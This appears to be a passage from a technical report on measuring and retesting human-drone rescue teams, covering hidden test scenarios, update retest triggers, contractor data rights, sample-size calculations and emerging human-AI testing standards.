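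Developers can also test the software on a substitute aircraft. The Department's examples range from a foam hobby aircraft to the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the dogfighting trials. Testing on a substitute is a cheap way to find software faults, but it can distort team measures. A slow hobby aircraft gives the operator longer to notice a problem, so intervention results will look too good unless testers match the time the operator would have in the intended aircraft.

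In the operational test, rescue operators search a real training site at the end of a shift. Safety rules allow only six triggered failures, and the operators catch five. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent, so this result is too imprecise to replace the simulator's. It is still a useful check on the simulation, because catching only one in six would have suggested that the simulation was missing something important.

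Once the team is in service, testers can replay randomly chosen flights to look for missed failures, and ask current operators to repeat the simulator scenarios every few months. The Department considers such testing necessary because complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular tests in realistic scenarios, and red teams that try to make the fielded system fail. It also warns that this work can disrupt operations and raise privacy concerns. These concerns can also affect the data, because operators who expect a supervisor to judge them by their intervention counts may intervene to improve the count.

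Testers learn more from a failure if they can see what the software was doing. The Department uses the term cognitive instrumentation for recording a machine's internal perception, reasoning and planning during tests and operation. If an operator misses a drone's approach to a tower, the record might show that the software never detected the tower, or that it did but ranked the alert below a battery warning. The first case calls for a better sensor or detector and the second for a different alert rule. The Department cautions that instrumentation can produce more data than testers can handle, and that some AI components may remain hard to understand even when instrumented.

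### Fixed reference scenarios

A reference scenario is a mission that testers can repeat exactly. For the drones, the scenario file would contain the map, the weather, the casualties' positions, the timing of each failure and the medics' messages. It would also contain the random seed, the number that makes the simulator produce the same random events each time. Without these details, a later team might succeed only because it had an easier mission.

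Fixed scenarios become outdated, however. If the rescue service starts working in forests, a set of scenarios from a damaged city will miss new problems. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing requires testers to keep an independent dataset for AI models, which developers never see, and to make it more comprehensive over time. The drone testers could apply the same idea to missions by keeping three groups of scenarios:

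- an unchanged core, which every version of the system faces
- a hidden group, which developers never see
- a changing group, which testers update from incidents and new missions.

Before replacing any core scenarios, testers should run the old and new ones on the same version of the system. Suppose operators catch 80 per cent of failures in the old scenarios and 70 per cent in the new. The new scenarios are about ten points harder, so a later score of 72 per cent on them does not mean the team has got worse. This ten-point difference is an estimate, and its error adds to the error of every later comparison between old and new scores.

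### When to test again

The manual requires the program manager to specify, in the plan for supporting the system after deployment, what will trigger further operational testing. The overall test plan must also name the measures that testers will have to re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Setting these triggers in advance is useful because a manager under pressure to release an update has a reason to call it minor. The drone programme might use these:

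| Change | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|
| Faster route-planning code, with the same routes and display | Automatic replay with a modelled operator |
| New wording, colour or order of alerts | Real operators in the simulator, with probes and intervention events |
| Software may now take back control without asking | Revised role table and hazard analysis, then operators in the simulator |
| New thermal camera | New machine-alone baseline, then operators in the simulator |
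| New region, season or group of operators | Core scenarios and new local ones |
| Two near misses in a month | Replay of both flights, then scenarios based on them |

The second row conflicts with code isolation, a common way of saving effort. The Department recommends separating safety-critical software from the rest so that changes to the rest need less testing. This works well for preventing a fault in the map display from spreading to the flight controls. But the colour of an alert is probably set in the less critical code, and changing it could make the operator miss a failing drone. Testers should therefore classify each change twice, by its effect on the software and by its effect on what the operator sees, knows or has to do.

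### Access to contractors' data

Testers cannot reuse a measure if the contractor owns the data and declines to share them. The manual tells test organisations to help write contracts that give them access to training and validation data, the models, the training methods, and documents describing the system's interfaces. The program manager must also secure the data rights.

These items are mostly useful for evaluating a model. To measure the team, the drone contract should also require time-stamped logs of alerts, commands and authority transfers, a record of what the screen displayed at each moment, and the drones' own estimates of their positions and remaining battery life. It should specify the file format and require the contractor to report any change in what a log entry means. If "manual control" used to begin when the operator touched the controls and now begins when the drone responds,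 handover times will appear to rise even though the team's performance hasn't changed.

Open system architecture can make measures easier to reuse. The Department prefers systems built from modules with government-owned interfaces, partly because testers can carry their instruments and measures from one system to another. These interfaces cost money to set up and maintain, and standard interfaces can limit a designer's freedom. The expense is easier to justify for a fleet that will receive updates for 15 years than for a short experiment.

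### What breaks a comparison

**Changed displays.** Suppose display 3 lists the drones by number, display 4 lists them by remaining battery, and correct answers to "Which drone has the least battery?" rise from 70 to 95 per cent. Operators know that fact better, but their total awareness score would also rise, even if they understood the rest of the mission no better. Testers should report results for each question separately and base the questions on the operator's goals, which change less often than the screen layout.

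Operators improve with practice whether or not the machine improves, as the Arizona State drone crews did. If operators catch 70 per cent of failures before an update and 80 per cent six months later, testers need a comparison group that kept the old version to tell how much of the gain came from the update. If that group improved from 70 to 78 per cent, only about two of the ten points can be attributed to the update. Using new operators for each test removes the practice effect, but it is expensive and the groups may differ in ability.

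Shortening a trust scale from seven answer options to five, perhaps to fit a tablet, makes old and new scores hard to compare. A 5 on the old scale is two-thirds of the way up, but the nearest choices on the new one are 3 and 4, which are halfway and three-quarters of the way up. No formula can recover what each person would have answered. Testers can give both forms to the same operators, in varying order, and estimate how the averages correspond, but keeping the old form is simpler.

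**Designing to the test.** Developers who know that all the scripted failures involve towers and lost links may add excellent alerts for both. The hit rate in the core scenarios could then rise from 80 to 95 per cent while the rate in the hidden scenarios stays at 75. That gain is real, since those failures are now less dangerous, but it overstates how much the team has improved in general.

Test data is harder to keep secret under continuous testing. The Department's guidebook recommends a single test team that works closely with developers, while its manual requires testers to withhold the independent data from them. Close contact helps developers fix problems quickly, and independence protects the final judgement. A programme can do both by leaving the hidden scenarios with a few testers who do not attend the daily development meetings and who release only overall scores. Each score still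 reveals something about the scenarios, so the testers also need to replace them from time to time.

### A drop after an update

Suppose an update changes how the drones signal that they need help. In the reference scenarios, operators made 16 of 20 needed interventions before the update. A second group of equally experienced operators makes 12 of 20 after it. The hit rate has dropped by 20 percentage points, from 80 to 60 per cent. Treating the events as independent, testers can calculate the standard error of the drop and its approximate 95 per cent confidence interval:

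standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14

interval = 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.14 ≈ −0.08 to 0.48

The true change could plausibly be anything from an eight-point improvement to a 48-point drop. Because this interval includes zero, the testers have not established that the update did harm, but they have not shown that it is harmless either. The best single estimate is still a 20-point drop, and a test of this size had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a real drop that large.

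For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of needed interventions per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 78

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Testers would need about 80 independent events per version. In the simulator test that produced the original 16 out of 20, only a fifth of the decision points required help, so getting 80 such events would take about 400 decision points per version.

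As with repeated missions, events from the same operator are rarely independent. If ten operators each face eight events, with the same correlation of 0.2 as in the earlier example, the 80 events provide only as much information as about 33 independent events (80 / (1 + 7 × 0.2)). Matching the information from 80 independent events would take 24 operators with eight events each.

Testing the same operators on the same events with both versions would usually reduce the number of events needed, but 20 would still be too few here. In the clearest possible case, the operators miss the same four events as before and four new ones. If the versions were equally good, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so this result would not be strong evidence of a difference. The operators might also remember the events from the first test.

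Many programmes would rather test whether an update is safe enough, which takes even more data. Suppose the testers will accept a drop in the hit rate of up to ten percentage points. If the true hit rate remains 80 per cent, they need about 250 needed interventions per version for an 80 per cent chance that the confidence interval will rule out a larger drop. Few programmes could collect that much data for every update.

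The testers have to decide what to do before they have that much evidence. They can start by examining the eight misses. If seven involved the new signal, that would be a much better reason to suspect the update than the totals alone. They should also compare unneeded interventions, since a fall in both needed and unneeded interventions could mean that operators have become more reluctant to step in. Meanwhile, the rescue service could return to the earlier version, an option the manual expects testers to support for fielded systems that develop problems.

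Task-based certification is a less drastic response. As the Department describes it, a system is approved for particular tasks and others are added as evidence accumulates, much as a trainee earns one qualification at a time. The updated drones could keep their approval for open parkland but lose it for flights near towers until the testers have more data. This is a good use of limited evidence if the tasks are separate. It is riskier for a team because one operator has to divide attention among all the tasks. Approving each task individually does not show that the operator can manage a drone near a tower while confirming casualties from three others.

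Frequent updates create two more problems. If testers run a test every week at the 5 per cent level, they can expect two or three statistically significant results a year even if no update has any effect. They can also miss a slow decline. If each of ten updates lowers the hit rate by two percentage points, no comparison with the previous version is likely to look alarming, but the team has lost a total of 20 points. Testers should therefore compare every major version with both the original reference and its predecessor.

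The Department suggests plotting failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions over time, as engineers do to track a product's growing reliability. This could reveal the slow decline. The Department notes that most of the statistical models used with these plots ignore changes in the environment, so a forecast based on summer flights could be badly wrong in winter.

### How far standardisation has come

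Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues reviewed the field in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, first published in 2018, and found no agreed set of benchmark measures. They selected ten common measures from more than 100. Four concern the human (judgement, attention allocation, mental computation and errors), three concern the machine (the attention it demands, its state and its errors), and three concern the team (productive time, cohesion and interventions). The final list does not include situational awareness or role clarity.

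Some of the ten measures would need more work before testers could use them as benchmarks. Productive time includes unscheduled manual operation, so six minutes spent rescuing a drone under manual control would count as productive. Damacharla and colleagues say that interventions need more study before anyone can set a standard, and that a drone team's scores would need to be interpreted differently from a healthcare assistant's.

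Later efforts have improved the testing process more than the measures. Human readiness levels rate how ready a system is for its users on a nine-point scale, from early research on human capabilities to monitored use in operations. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) published the scale as a US standard in 2021. A programme can use it to check whether evidence about people is keeping up with evidence about the technology, but the scale does not set a pass mark for awareness or role clarity.

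In *Proposed Standard* (2025), HFES announced plans for a more specific standard, Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE). It would cover how people and AI perform together, whether people notice and handle the AI's mistakes, and whether the AI's presence changes human performance in unintended ways. The planned contents include test scenarios, methods and measures, and a testing process organised by human readiness level. A working group of 12 members from defence, industry and universities formed in October 2024 and has concentrated on an outline. HFES still lists HAISTE as a proposed standard, so testers cannot yet claim to comply with it.

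The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a more flexible approach. In August 2026 it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for public comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, using a set of events and tools to produce data on the concepts they want to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". The flexibility suits the wide range of AI systems, but two organisations could follow the method and produce scores that are not comparable.

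International standards bodies are working on related topics. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) applies existing software-testing standards to AI systems and chooses tests based on the systems' risks. ISO/IEC's *Requirements and Guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* (2026) is closer to teamwork, but the project had only reached the end of its new-project ballot in April 2026.

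The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone further in defining a team. Its 2024 guidance distinguishes cooperation, in which an AI system helps a person reach the person's own goal, from collaboration, in which the two work together towards a shared goal. The agency expects collaborating systems to support shared situational awareness. The guidance could help testers decide which constructs to measure for a given system, but they would still have to choose the probes and thresholds.

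The drone programme can compare its own versions without any of these standards, as long as it keeps its records, scenarios and scoring rules consistent. Choosing between drone teams from two suppliers is harder. If one supplier reports that its team made 85 per cent of the needed interventions and the other reports 75 per cent, the first may have written easier scenarios. Until a common standard exists, the buyer would have to run both teams through the same missions and score them by the same rules.
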